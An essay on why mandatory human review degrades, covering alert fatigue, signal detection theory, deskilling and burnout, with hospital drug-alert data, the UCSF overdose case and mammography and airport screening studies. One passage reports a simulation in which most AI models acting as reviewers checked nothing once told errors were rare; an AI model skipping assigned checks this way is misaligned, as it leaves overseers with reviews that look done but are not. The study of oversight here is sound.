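# Alert fatigue, loss of skill and burnout under mandatory human review

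## What a mandatory review asks of the reviewer

A review control is a rule that an action or decision may not go ahead until a person has looked at it and responded. Such rules are common where mistakes can be serious. Hospital software holds a prescription until the doctor has answered a warning about it. Programmers approve an AI agent's commands before it runs them, doctors who work for insurers sign computer-proposed refusals of treatment, and security analysts close every alert from a monitoring system. Legislators have begun to require something similar for AI more broadly. Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people must oversee the systems that the law classes as high-risk.

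Mandatory review is meant to prevent harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when necessary, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. By that measure, having a person in the process is weak evidence that oversight works. Most items that reach a reviewer are harmless, and often they require little judgment. People who do this work for long may stop reading the items, lose the skill they need to review them, or burn out.

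### Attention and judgement

Every review control takes up attention, because somebody has to stop, read and respond, but it may not require judgement. For example, a guard who must press a button each time a door opens, but cannot keep it shut, has to watch the door without having any decision to make.

A review involves judgement only if the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to reach a different answer, and if that answer would change the outcome. If either condition fails, the review takes up the reviewer's attention without affecting the outcome. The reviewer is then only providing a signature, and is in the situation Gaube and colleagues warn about, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

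Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reached a similar test in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, drawing on philosophy, law and psychology. Their overseer needs causal power (an available action that averts the risk), epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and choose the action), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). They exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or objecting in a workplace where nobody acts on objections. Their example for self-control is a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. The example makes attention and judgement harder to separate, because a reviewer with every formal power can be unable to use it once the job has worn out the attention that judgement depends on.

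The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in Britain, has its own list of criteria in draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM). According to the March 2026 version of the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, human involvement is meaningful when the person reviews the decision early enough to affect it, can influence the outcome, has the authority to alter it, understands the system's logic and limits, and takes the relevant data into account. The list does not include having enough time to do all this. The ICO also wants the criteria to apply to every decision about a person, and it rejects spot checks because some people would then get no human consideration. Reviewing every decision makes sense if the aim is to give each person a hearing, but it also makes the volume of review as high as possible.

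Poland's public employment service failed the test because its client advisers were short of information, time, competence and authority. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes the case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers had the formal power to change the category, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and the results on screen were hard to check against the individual case. Some local managers also discouraged or forbade changes.

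A reviewer can also have room for judgement and not use it. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, recruiting managers saw each candidate's answers alongside a red, amber or green score. They had been trained to review every candidate, but they concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. Nothing in the case study suggests that the managers lacked the power to advance a red candidate. The ICO's wider concern was how managers handle large numbers of applications.

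### Four hundred requests a day

The base rate is the share of reviewed items that are harmful or wrong. The hit rate is the share of those items that the reviewer stops. A false alarm is a stop, or a machine's alert, on a harmless item.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to experiments on the senses, connects them. As *Beyond detection rate* explains it, the observer has noisy evidence that a signal is present, so harmless items sometimes look bad and harmful ones sometimes look fine. The observer sets a threshold and objects whenever the evidence exceeds it. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful items but also stops more harmless ones. Sensitivity, which is separate from the threshold, is how well the observer can tell the two kinds of item apart. In the simplest version of the theory, it is *d′* = *z*(H) − *z*(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the share of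 harmless items stopped, and *z* turns a proportion into a distance on the normal curve. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied the theory to people who look for inaccurate and unfair outputs from AI.

Suppose a good reviewer sees 400 requests a day, of which 2 are harmful, and stops 90% of the harmful requests and only 5% of the harmless ones. On average, the reviewer would correctly stop 1.8 requests a day and wrongly stop 19.9, so about 2 of every 22 stops would be correct.

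Harmful requests are so scarce that even a careful reviewer, with a small error rate on the other 398, will flag many more harmless requests than harmful ones. *Measuring people’s covariational reasoning in Bayesian situations* shows the same effect with a breathalyser. Every positive result is correct if the test has no false positives, but only half are correct if the false-positive rate is 10% and few drivers are drunk.

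Now let the reviewer become more reluctant to object, with sensitivity unchanged at a *d′* of about 2.9. The theory then gives these figures:

| Harmless requests stopped | Harmful requests stopped | Wrong stops a day | Harmful requests missed a day | Share of stops that are right | A miss must be this many times as costly as a wrong stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 19.9 | 0.2 | 8% | 117 |
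| 1% | 73% | 4.0 | 0.55 | 27% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 0.4 | 1.1 | 69% | 1.7 |

The last column gives the ratio of the loss from a miss to the loss from a wrong stop that would make each threshold the best choice. The best threshold, meaning the one with the lowest total loss, is where the evidence favours "harmful" over "harmless" by a factor of 398/2 divided by this ratio. To justify stopping 5% of harmless requests, a miss has to be 117 times as bad as a wrong stop.

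It may well be that bad for the organisation, but the reviewer's experience is different. At the original threshold, the reviewer wrongly stops twenty requests a day and gets a complaint about each the same afternoon. A miss happens about once in five working days and may surface months later or never. Moving from the first row to the second spares the reviewer 16 arguments a day but lets one more harmful request through roughly every three days. A reviewer who learns from the feedback they receive will therefore object less.

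Experiments support the parts of this account separately. The threshold shifts with the payoffs of hits and false alarms, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* notes in setting out the theory. It also shifts with the base rate alone. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases* reports two studies of barely perceptible touch, with 43 and 39 participants. People reported a stimulus more readily when the experimenters had told them that one was likely, and less readily when it was unlikely, even though nobody was complaining about their false alarms. Screeners of X-ray images face a related problem, the low-prevalence effect, in which they tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

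Reading less carefully can also look like a sensible use of time. In a simulation in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), checking a whole draft took 27 minutes and missing an error meant losing 10 hours, so a full check saved time only if the error rate was above 4.5%. When told the rate was 2%, three in four of the AI models acting as reviewers checked nothing. This result is not evidence about people, but the break-even calculation is the same for anyone.

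A reviewer may raise fewer objections over time because they have stopped reading, or because they still read everything but have adopted a threshold for objecting that serves their own interests rather than the organisation's. Training in how to spot harmful requests would not help with either problem.

### How reviewers wear down

An alert is a message that interrupts a person to get a response, and to override it is to dismiss it and carry on. An override may be right or wrong. Alert fatigue is a lasting fall in *appropriate* responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many useless ones. Overriding nine warnings out of ten does not in itself show that a doctor has alert fatigue if those nine were pointless.

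Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguished and tested two explanations of alert fatigue in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. The first is overload, in which people get more information than they have the time and attention to handle, and can no longer pick out the alerts that matter. Uninformative alerts add to the overload, so if overload is the cause, the remedy is to send fewer of them.

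The second explanation is habituation, which medical papers often call desensitisation. Repeated exposure to the same prompt dulls the response, even if the total number of prompts is modest. If so, a new alert should become less effective after its first months, and changing its appearance should restore the effect. In the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York, Ancker and colleagues found more evidence of overload than of habituation. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept any of them. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, though six is a small sample for ruling out habituation. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so "overload" in this study means too many reminders in one visit rather than a heavy caseload.

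Designers of alarm systems usually set the threshold very low to avoid missing anything, so most of the alarms a human reviewer sees are false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting cry-wolf phenomenon, in which operators lose trust in the system and respond more slowly and less often.

Automation bias is the opposite problem, trusting a machine too much. A reviewer with this bias accepts output that their own check would have shown to be wrong. The bias does not depend on accumulated tedium, so it can affect even the first case of the day. The EDPS points out that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, regardless of who signs it.

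The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection as time spent watching goes on. Part of it may be a shift in the threshold at which observers report a signal. In an experiment in *Self-control enhances vigilance performance in temporally irregular tasks*, false alarms fell from 15% in the first watch period to 7.6% in the fourth, as observers responded less altogether. A poorer ability to tell signals from noise would not by itself explain that drop.

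Deskilling is the loss of a skill once held, because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the abilities that oversight requires. They also worry that newcomers may never acquire those abilities, a problem that differs from deskilling but leaves the organisation equally short of competent reviewers. Their position paper draws together other people's studies, and how far the claim holds depends on the trade.

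Burnout is a work-related state that goes beyond ordinary tiredness at the end of a shift. The psychologist Christina Maslach, whose questionnaire became the standard measure of it, distinguished three dimensions: exhaustion, a detached or cynical attitude to the work and the people it serves, and a sense of achieving little. High review volume most obviously affects exhaustion. A review in which no answer changes anything seems more likely to produce the sense of achieving little, and could do so even at a fairly low volume.

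### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes many of these problems in industrial plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers regard human operators as unreliable and so automate whatever they can. The operators keep the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

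Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skill fades without use. A formerly experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner and make the process oscillate around its target. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often, and they develop a working understanding of a plant only by acting on it and seeing what happens. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator summoned by an alarm has no time for that. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than average. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to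 have.

Watching is no easier, she argued, citing vigilance research from 1950, because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the source, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

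Her most radical point was that a person cannot check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer decides faster and weighs more factors. The person can only ask whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the plant installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear whose decision should prevail. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

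This applies fully only where the reviewer has to redo the machine's work with the same information. A reviewer who knows something the machine does not, such as what the patient said this morning, has a task that is both possible and useful. Unlike most reviewers, Bainbridge's operators also had to take control of a physical process, whereas a claims reviewer only has to say no. Her paper is mainly an argument, with few measurements of its own.

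As remedies, she proposed a short period of hands-on control in each shift, practice on simulators, and computers that reach their decisions in steps and at a speed the operator can follow. She advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting it. Frequent alarms, however, give operators plenty of practice in thinking about the process. This seems to conflict with the research on alert fatigue, unless the effect depends on how many of the alarms require real thought. Her last irony, which follows from this need for practice, is that the most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because operators rarely have to intervene.

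### What "predictable" would have to mean

If these accounts are right, the number of items, the share that are harmful and the reviewer's room for judgement should predict which reviews will deteriorate. The worst combination would be many items, few of them harmful, and little for the reviewer to decide.

This is only hindsight unless someone can determine the three quantities and rank review controls by them before knowing how the reviews turned out. The ranking would be wrong if reviewers of 400 nearly always harmless requests a day kept their hit rate for years, or if a review of a few difficult cases a week failed. Staffing, pay or managers' attitudes might matter more than all three quantities.

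Decay also has to mean a fall in the hit rate or in appropriate responses. A rise in overrides is not enough evidence, because it may reflect worse alerts rather than worse reviewers. The hit rate is hard to observe when nobody discovers the misses, so measuring it may require planting known harmful items in the stream as tests. With a ranking that worked, an organisation could set up tiered review before its reviewers wore out, giving the riskiest items close human attention and the rest less or none.

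Volume can be counted, and the base rate can be estimated from planted items or later audits. Reviewers' room for judgement is harder to establish from outside. In the Polish employment offices, the written procedure let advisers overrule the algorithm, but an outsider would have had to ask about their caseloads and managers to learn how little they could do so in practice.

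## Drug-safety warnings in hospitals

When a doctor prescribes electronically, the ordering software checks the new drug against the patient's record before it accepts the order. It shows an interaction alert if a commercial database lists the new drug and one of the patient's current drugs as a risky pair. It shows an allergy alert if the new drug resembles something on the patient's allergy list.

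*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) describes how allergy alerts work at a 1,306-bed hospital in Birmingham, Alabama. A match is definite if the prescribed drug is the same as the one in the patient's allergy record, such as penicillin for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. It is probable if the drug is in the same class, such as codeine for a patient allergic to morphine, and possible if the relation within an allergen group is looser. Any match halts the order. The doctor can agree with the alert, or override it and choose a reason from a list. Unlike the Polish job advisers, the doctor has real authority to do either, but many of the alerts leave very little to decide.

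In 2023 the Birmingham software issued 101,492 allergy alerts about 9,111 patients, and prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Across the hospital, they accepted about 3 of 278 alerts a day.

### Why an override may be right

Birmingham's figure is high, but overriding alerts is common elsewhere too. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They calculated a pooled override rate of 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. For allergy alerts, Masud and colleagues cite a recent systematic review that found override rates of 44% to 97%.

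Many of these overrides are good decisions. Only 9.7% of the Birmingham alerts were definite matches. In 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug that set off the alert, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. A doctor who knows that a patient took the drug last month without trouble should override the alert. Some of the recorded "allergies" were reactions such as nausea and vomiting, which do not involve the immune system. Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of its allergy alerts, although they assumed that patients who had received a drug before had tolerated it.

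The same data also suggest that prescribers may not have been weighing each alert, since override rates hardly varied with the patient's history or the severity of the reaction. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts about life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default. The most common reason, "Interaction noted, will take precautions", would suit almost any alert.

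Nearly uniform overriding could still be correct if nearly all the alerts were false, whatever the patient's history. To find out, somebody has to read the patients' charts and judge each override. Across studies that did this for interaction alerts, O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to more than 90%. The range probably reflects different standards of judgement as well as different hospitals. Masud and colleagues cite research that links inappropriate overrides to a sixfold higher risk of harm from a drug.

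### Overload or habituation

Ancker and colleagues' study of New York clinicians is one of the few to test overload and habituation against each other. It covered 430,803 visits between January 2010 and June 2013. The software produced 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 interaction and allergy alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders and nearly 1,000 drug alerts a year. The median clinician accepted 19.4% of the reminders, and clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts.

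Ancker and colleagues found the 30% fall in acceptance with each further reminder per visit by comparing different clinicians. Those who received more than the median of 3.2 reminders a visit accepted 15.8% of them, and those who received fewer accepted 26.7%. The study did not compare the same clinician's visits with few and many reminders, so other differences between clinicians could explain part of the gap. For example, some may have had sicker patients, and the study adjusted for illness only roughly, by counting recorded conditions.

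About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats, meaning that the same clinician had already received the same alert about the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders also fell as repeats became more common, by 10% for each 5-percentage-point rise in their share. Drug alerts showed a similar pattern, but clinicians already accepted almost none of them, so acceptance could hardly fall further.

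Ancker and colleagues treated repeats as a sign of overload, because a repeat rarely contains new information. But repeats could just as well cause habituation. A clinician who had a good reason to override a reminder the first time may also still have that reason when it repeats. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats if they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 51.9% if they had accepted it. The result for repeats therefore supports overload less clearly than the result for the number of reminders per visit.

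The direct test of habituation covered only 46 clinicians and six new reminders, none of which were drug alerts. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one reminder, which was for flu vaccination in people over 65. Many of them had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The clinics had also used the same records software since 2003, so clinicians may have grown used to its pop-ups years before the six reminders appeared. If so, a new message in the familiar box would not restore their attention.

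A randomised study by Embi and Leonard (2012), which Ancker and colleagues cite, did find a decline over time. Doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. This looks like habituation, though the doctors may also have learned which patients were unlikely to join.

A much larger study in Seoul is harder to interpret. In *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020) analysed 2.7 million medication alerts to 993 doctors over the first 18 months of a new records system. The override rate averaged 61.9% and turned upward at month 12, with a mean difference of 4.9% between the first year and the following six months. However, the software was also issuing more alerts by then, and overrides rose most among the doctors who received the most alerts, as would be expected if overload were the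 cause. Habituation should also have appeared in the first few months rather than after a year. The alerts appeared beneath the prescription without blocking it, so doctors could ignore them without clicking. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether the overrides were appropriate.

The evidence for overload has gaps too. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review that found no relationship, across studies, between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode. They also cite a study of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which experts read the charts to judge which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with an inappropriate override was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. That study is small, but it is better evidence of alert fatigue than most of the larger ones because it measured inappropriate overrides instead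 of all overrides.

Overload within a single visit is thus the better-supported explanation. Habituation to drug alerts remains largely untested, because when clinicians accept fewer than 1 in 100 alerts, their acceptance rate can hardly fall any further.

In the same clinics, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug alerts and physicians 0.2%, and the difference persisted after adjustment for how ill their patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Nobody checked whether the extra acceptances were correct, so they could reflect more careful reading or more deference to the software.

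### The overdose at UCSF

In July 2013, the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old boy 38 times his intended dose of an antibiotic after staff dismissed the warnings about it. Robert Wachter, a physician at UCSF, reconstructed the case in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

The boy, Pablo Garcia, had come in for a routine colonoscopy. He had a rare genetic disease, and according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), he should have taken a single dose of Septra, a common antibiotic, that evening. Wachter explains in a passage reproduced on the blog Isegoria that two hospital policies complicated the order. Doctors had to prescribe in milligrams per kilogram for patients under 40 kilograms, and Garcia weighed 38.6 kilograms. A "5 percent" policy then required the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan, to send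 the order back for the doctor to enter the exact number of milligrams.

Chan sent a text message, and the doctor reopened the order. The intended dose was 160 milligrams, or one tablet. But if the software treats 160 as milligrams per kilogram, it multiplies 160 by the patient's weight of 38.6 kilograms to get 6,176 milligrams, or about 38½ tablets.

According to The Hospitalist, the software flagged the dose at every stage, and each time a person let it stand. As a safeguard, a pharmacist had to approve every order for a child before it could reach a nurse. *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book on O'Reilly's site, describes that as Chan's job. A robot then packed the tablets. Chan told Wachter, in a passage quoted on the blog Rough Type, that the hospital had eliminated a pharmacist's step for orders that went to the robot.

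The nurse was the last person who could have stopped the overdose. In an interview for The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016), Wachter said the nurse remembered thinking what a good kid Garcia was to take all those pills, which filled half a cup. Hours later, Garcia had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

According to Wachter, the warning about this enormous overdose looked like the trivial ones that staff dismissed all day. MetaFilter's *The Overdose* (2015), which summarizes his articles, describes alerts as so common that doctors and pharmacists learn to ignore them. Someone who clears hundreds of similar warnings can notice a different one only by reading each of them, but has learned from experience that reading them is rarely useful.

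Alert fatigue explains only part of the sequence. The two policies created a confusing order, and the nurse's trust in what the computer and robot had sent seems closer to automation bias. UCSF had also decided against maximum dose limits in the software, according to an extract from Wachter on the blog Slackfeed (2015). Such limits, which work even when nobody is paying attention, would have greyed out doses several times above the published maximum.

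Overriding a warning can also be fatal when there is no evidence of fatigue. CRICO, which insures Harvard's hospitals against malpractice claims, describes one such case in *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011). A patient at a rehabilitation facility was ordered 625 micrograms of digoxin, a heart drug, instead of 62. The pharmacist received a warning that the dose exceeded the daily maximum, overrode it, and did not call the doctor as hospital policy required. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died. CRICO's account does not establish how many other warnings the pharmacist had seen that day, so we cannot tell whether the override resulted from alert fatigue or a single bad decision.

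### Pruning the alerts

Hospitals have responded mainly by removing alerts. One health system reported in HIMSS's *Reducing Medication Errors by Revamping MCDS Alerting the Goldilocks Principle* (2023) that it had cut irrelevant drug-interaction alerts by 72%, low-yield dose alerts by 64% and spurious duplicate-order alerts by 45%. A children's hospital in Tennessee cut its interruptive interaction alerts by 40%, according to *Optimizing Hospital Electronic Prescribing Systems*, a review of such projects.

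Reducing the number of alerts benefits staff by interrupting them less often, but the override rate is a poor measure of whether they pay more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital discontinued irrelevant interaction alerts. If pharmacists received 100 alerts and accepted 7, removing 50 that they would have overridden anyway would leave 7 accepted out of 50. The override rate would fall from 93% to 86% even if nobody read the alerts more carefully.

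A hospital group in Singapore reported a far bigger improvement after it revised seven interruptive alerts. *Optimizing Best Practice Advisory alerts in electronic medical records* (Ng, Kansal and colleagues, 2023) compared 2018, before the revision, with 2021, after it. The total number of interruptive alerts fell by 59.6%, and the share that staff acted on rose from 8% to 54.7%. Most of the alerts in this study were reminders and prompts to review a patient's allergies, not warnings that two drugs interact.

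Some of the alerts the group changed had required little judgment from doctors. One made doctors record for every new inpatient that the patient should receive full resuscitation. The group made full resuscitation the default and switched the alert off. Allergy prompts had appeared even when a doctor ordered a blood test or opened the ordering screen to look something up, so the group restricted them to medication orders.

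Nurses had received the allergy prompts too, although local rules did not let them verify allergies. In 2018 they received about 69,000 alerts a month from the seven revised types and acted on less than 0.01%. By 2021 they received 183 a month and acted on 97.6%. The rate rose because the hospital had stopped sending nurses alerts they had no authority to resolve, not because they had started paying more attention.

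For staff as a whole, multiplying the monthly number of alerts by the share acted on gives a rough count of the responses:

| | Alerts a month, 2018 | Acted on, 2018 | Alerts a month, 2021 | Acted on, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All interruptive alerts | 297,178 | 8.0%, or about 23,800 | 120,093 | 54.7%, or about 65,700 |
| The seven revised alerts | 241,308 | 32.6%, or about 78,700 | 61,968 | 72.6%, or about 45,000 |

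The 2018 figures cannot both be right. The total includes the seven revised alerts, yet staff appear to have acted on three times as many of these as of all alerts combined. Multiplying monthly medians gives only approximate counts, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

Whether attention recovered depends on which figure is wrong. If the 8% is correct, removing alerts that everyone ignored would have raised the share of alerts acted on to only about 20%. Better alerts, more attentive staff or both would have to explain the rest of the rise to 54.7%. If the figure for the seven alerts is correct, staff were already acting on at least 26% of all alerts in 2018. Removing only ignored alerts would then have raised the share to about 65%, which is above the 54.7% the hospital reached, and staff would have acted on fewer alerts in 2021 than before.

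Ng and colleagues also report that staff responded more often to alerts the project had not revised, and suggest that less noise made the remaining alerts easier to notice. This is weak evidence of recovered attention, because the number of alert types rose from 54 to 360 over the period, so most of the unrevised alerts in 2021 did not exist in 2018. A better test would follow one alert whose trigger, wording and recipients stayed the same, and have reviewers judge whether responses to it became more appropriate after other alerts disappeared.

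Removing the most ignored alerts is also difficult, because someone often wants to keep them. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, examined about 1,500 types of interruptive alert at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, excluding interaction and allergy alerts. Eleven types produced nearly half of all overrides. Some had faulty triggers that the hospital could fix. Others existed to satisfy regulators, and staff overrode between 86% and 96% of them.

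Administrators and clinicians may disagree about whether an alert is working. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators counted an alert as successful if it functioned as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. Clinicians wanted it to change treatment and improve results for patients, so an alert that they all dismiss can still meet the administrators' standard for years.

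### Effects on patients

Removing alerts carries a risk because some of them change what clinicians prescribe. *The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, a systematic review of alerts in pharmacies, includes a randomised trial of warnings based on patients' laboratory results. In that trial, errors affected 49% of drug orders under usual care and 33% with the alerts. In another study in the review, pharmacies dispensed eight dangerous drug combinations 31% less often after an interaction alert began.

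Well-targeted interruptions can also work in a doctor's office. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* describes an alert for patients with bacterial sinusitis. The clinics first ran the alert silently, recording cases without showing it on screen. After they turned it on, the share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%. Doctors took a median of seven seconds to acknowledge the alert and bypassed it only 58 times in about 3,000. The alert was worth reading because it appeared when doctors were making a choice they had usually been getting wrong.

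At the other extreme, some alerts take up attention without affecting care. The University of Iowa's hospital had an alert that interrupted clinicians when at least two of a patient's drugs had been on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports the effects of changing it to a passive notice. Over six months, clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305. The median time that drugs stayed on hold went from 81.5 to 85.6 hours, a difference that could be due to chance, and reports of safety problems did not increase. The extra clicks seem to have had no benefit for patients.

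In general, there is little evidence on how pruning alerts affects patients. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. The effect on staff is also uncertain. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* points out that clinicians may not feel less fatigued even if they see fewer alerts and accept more of them. That study found that junior doctors were likely to suffer most. In Singapore, junior doctors entered most of the prescriptions but had no seat on the committee that chose which alerts to change.

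The Singapore group looked for harm and found no serious safety event to which the changes had contributed, but it relied on incidents that staff had reported. One alert that it removed had prompted doctors to take out urinary catheters after three days, because a catheter left in place can cause infection. Between 2018 and 2021 the infection rate rose from 3.39 to 4.26 per 1,000 days of catheter use in intensive care, and from 2.68 to 3.57 in the community hospital. Neither rise was statistically significant, but the figures are too imprecise to rule out that removing the alert caused infections. Ng and colleagues did not review patients' charts, and they counted a click on "accept" as action without checking whether the clinician then did what the alert recommended.

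## Second readings in breast screening

Like hospital drug alerts, screening mammograms (breast X-rays) are numerous and rarely reveal a real problem. Standard screening in Sweden finds cancer in about 5 women per 1,000. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the figure at 3 or 4 in North America. It is nearly 9 in England, which invites women only every three years. European programmes nevertheless have two specialists read every examination, a practice known as double reading. Double reading should fail if high volume and a low base rate are enough to ruin a review.

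Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, describe the English procedure. Software groups one day's images from one machine into a batch covering about 40 women. Two readers go through the batch and decide whether to recall each woman for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group decides. Each reader must examine images from at least 5,000 women a year, which at the English rate would include about 44 detectable cancers. The trial's protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes the work as highly skilled but repetitive and "frequently intellectually unchallenging".

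Reading a mammogram takes more judgment than responding to a typical drug alert, because the reader has to search the image and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. But a second reading rarely finds an additional cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis which found that double reading detects 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 women screened.

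### The low-prevalence effect

People tend to miss rare targets even if they can look for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers whether pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs contained a tool. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures had one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to the summary in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. They also answered "no" much faster when tools were rare.

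Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, sets out the usual explanation, which is that when targets are rare, observers raise their threshold for reporting one and give up the search sooner. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a less worrying account, in which many of the misses are hasty responses that observers can correct if they get the chance. But in later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, letting observers correct their answers did not remove the low-prevalence effect.

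The rarity of a particular kind of target also affects how often people miss it. In an airport-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A radiologist who regularly finds cancers may still rarely see a particular sign of cancer.

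Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the effect among experts at work. Over nine months they added 100 old examinations, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal screening work of an American hospital. This raised the share of examinations with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists took part, and each added case had a single reader. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

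The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The cancers were therefore visible to experts who expected to see cancers. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance.

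A shift in threshold probably explains only part of the gap. The clinic figures correspond to a *d′* of about 1.4. If the radiologists had kept that *d′* and lowered their threshold until they raised false alarms on 27% of healthy women, they would still have missed about 23% of the cancers. Shorter searches in the clinic could explain the rest, but so could chance, since there were only 50 cancers.

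The laboratory differed from the clinic in more than the number of cancers. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation cannot explain the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patients are real. They could not run the ideal experiment, in which half of the patients in the clinic would have cancer, because radiologists would notice at once. The 30% is not the hospital's ordinary miss rate, because the planted cases included cancers that an earlier reader had overlooked.

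The low-prevalence effect can lower a reviewer's hit rate from the start of the first session, before the reviewer is tired or bored, so a rest break would not necessarily remove it.

### Planted threats at the airport

Airports routinely use test items like the planted cancers in the hospital study. In threat image projection, software adds the image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener flags it. Real bombs are so rare that, without these tests, an airport could wait years to learn anything about a screener's hit rate.

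*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) describes an airport study that used images of simulated threats to test a rule about breaks. One group of screeners worked for the usual 20 minutes at a time, and the other could work for up to an hour and choose when to stop. Both groups detected about the same share of the threats.

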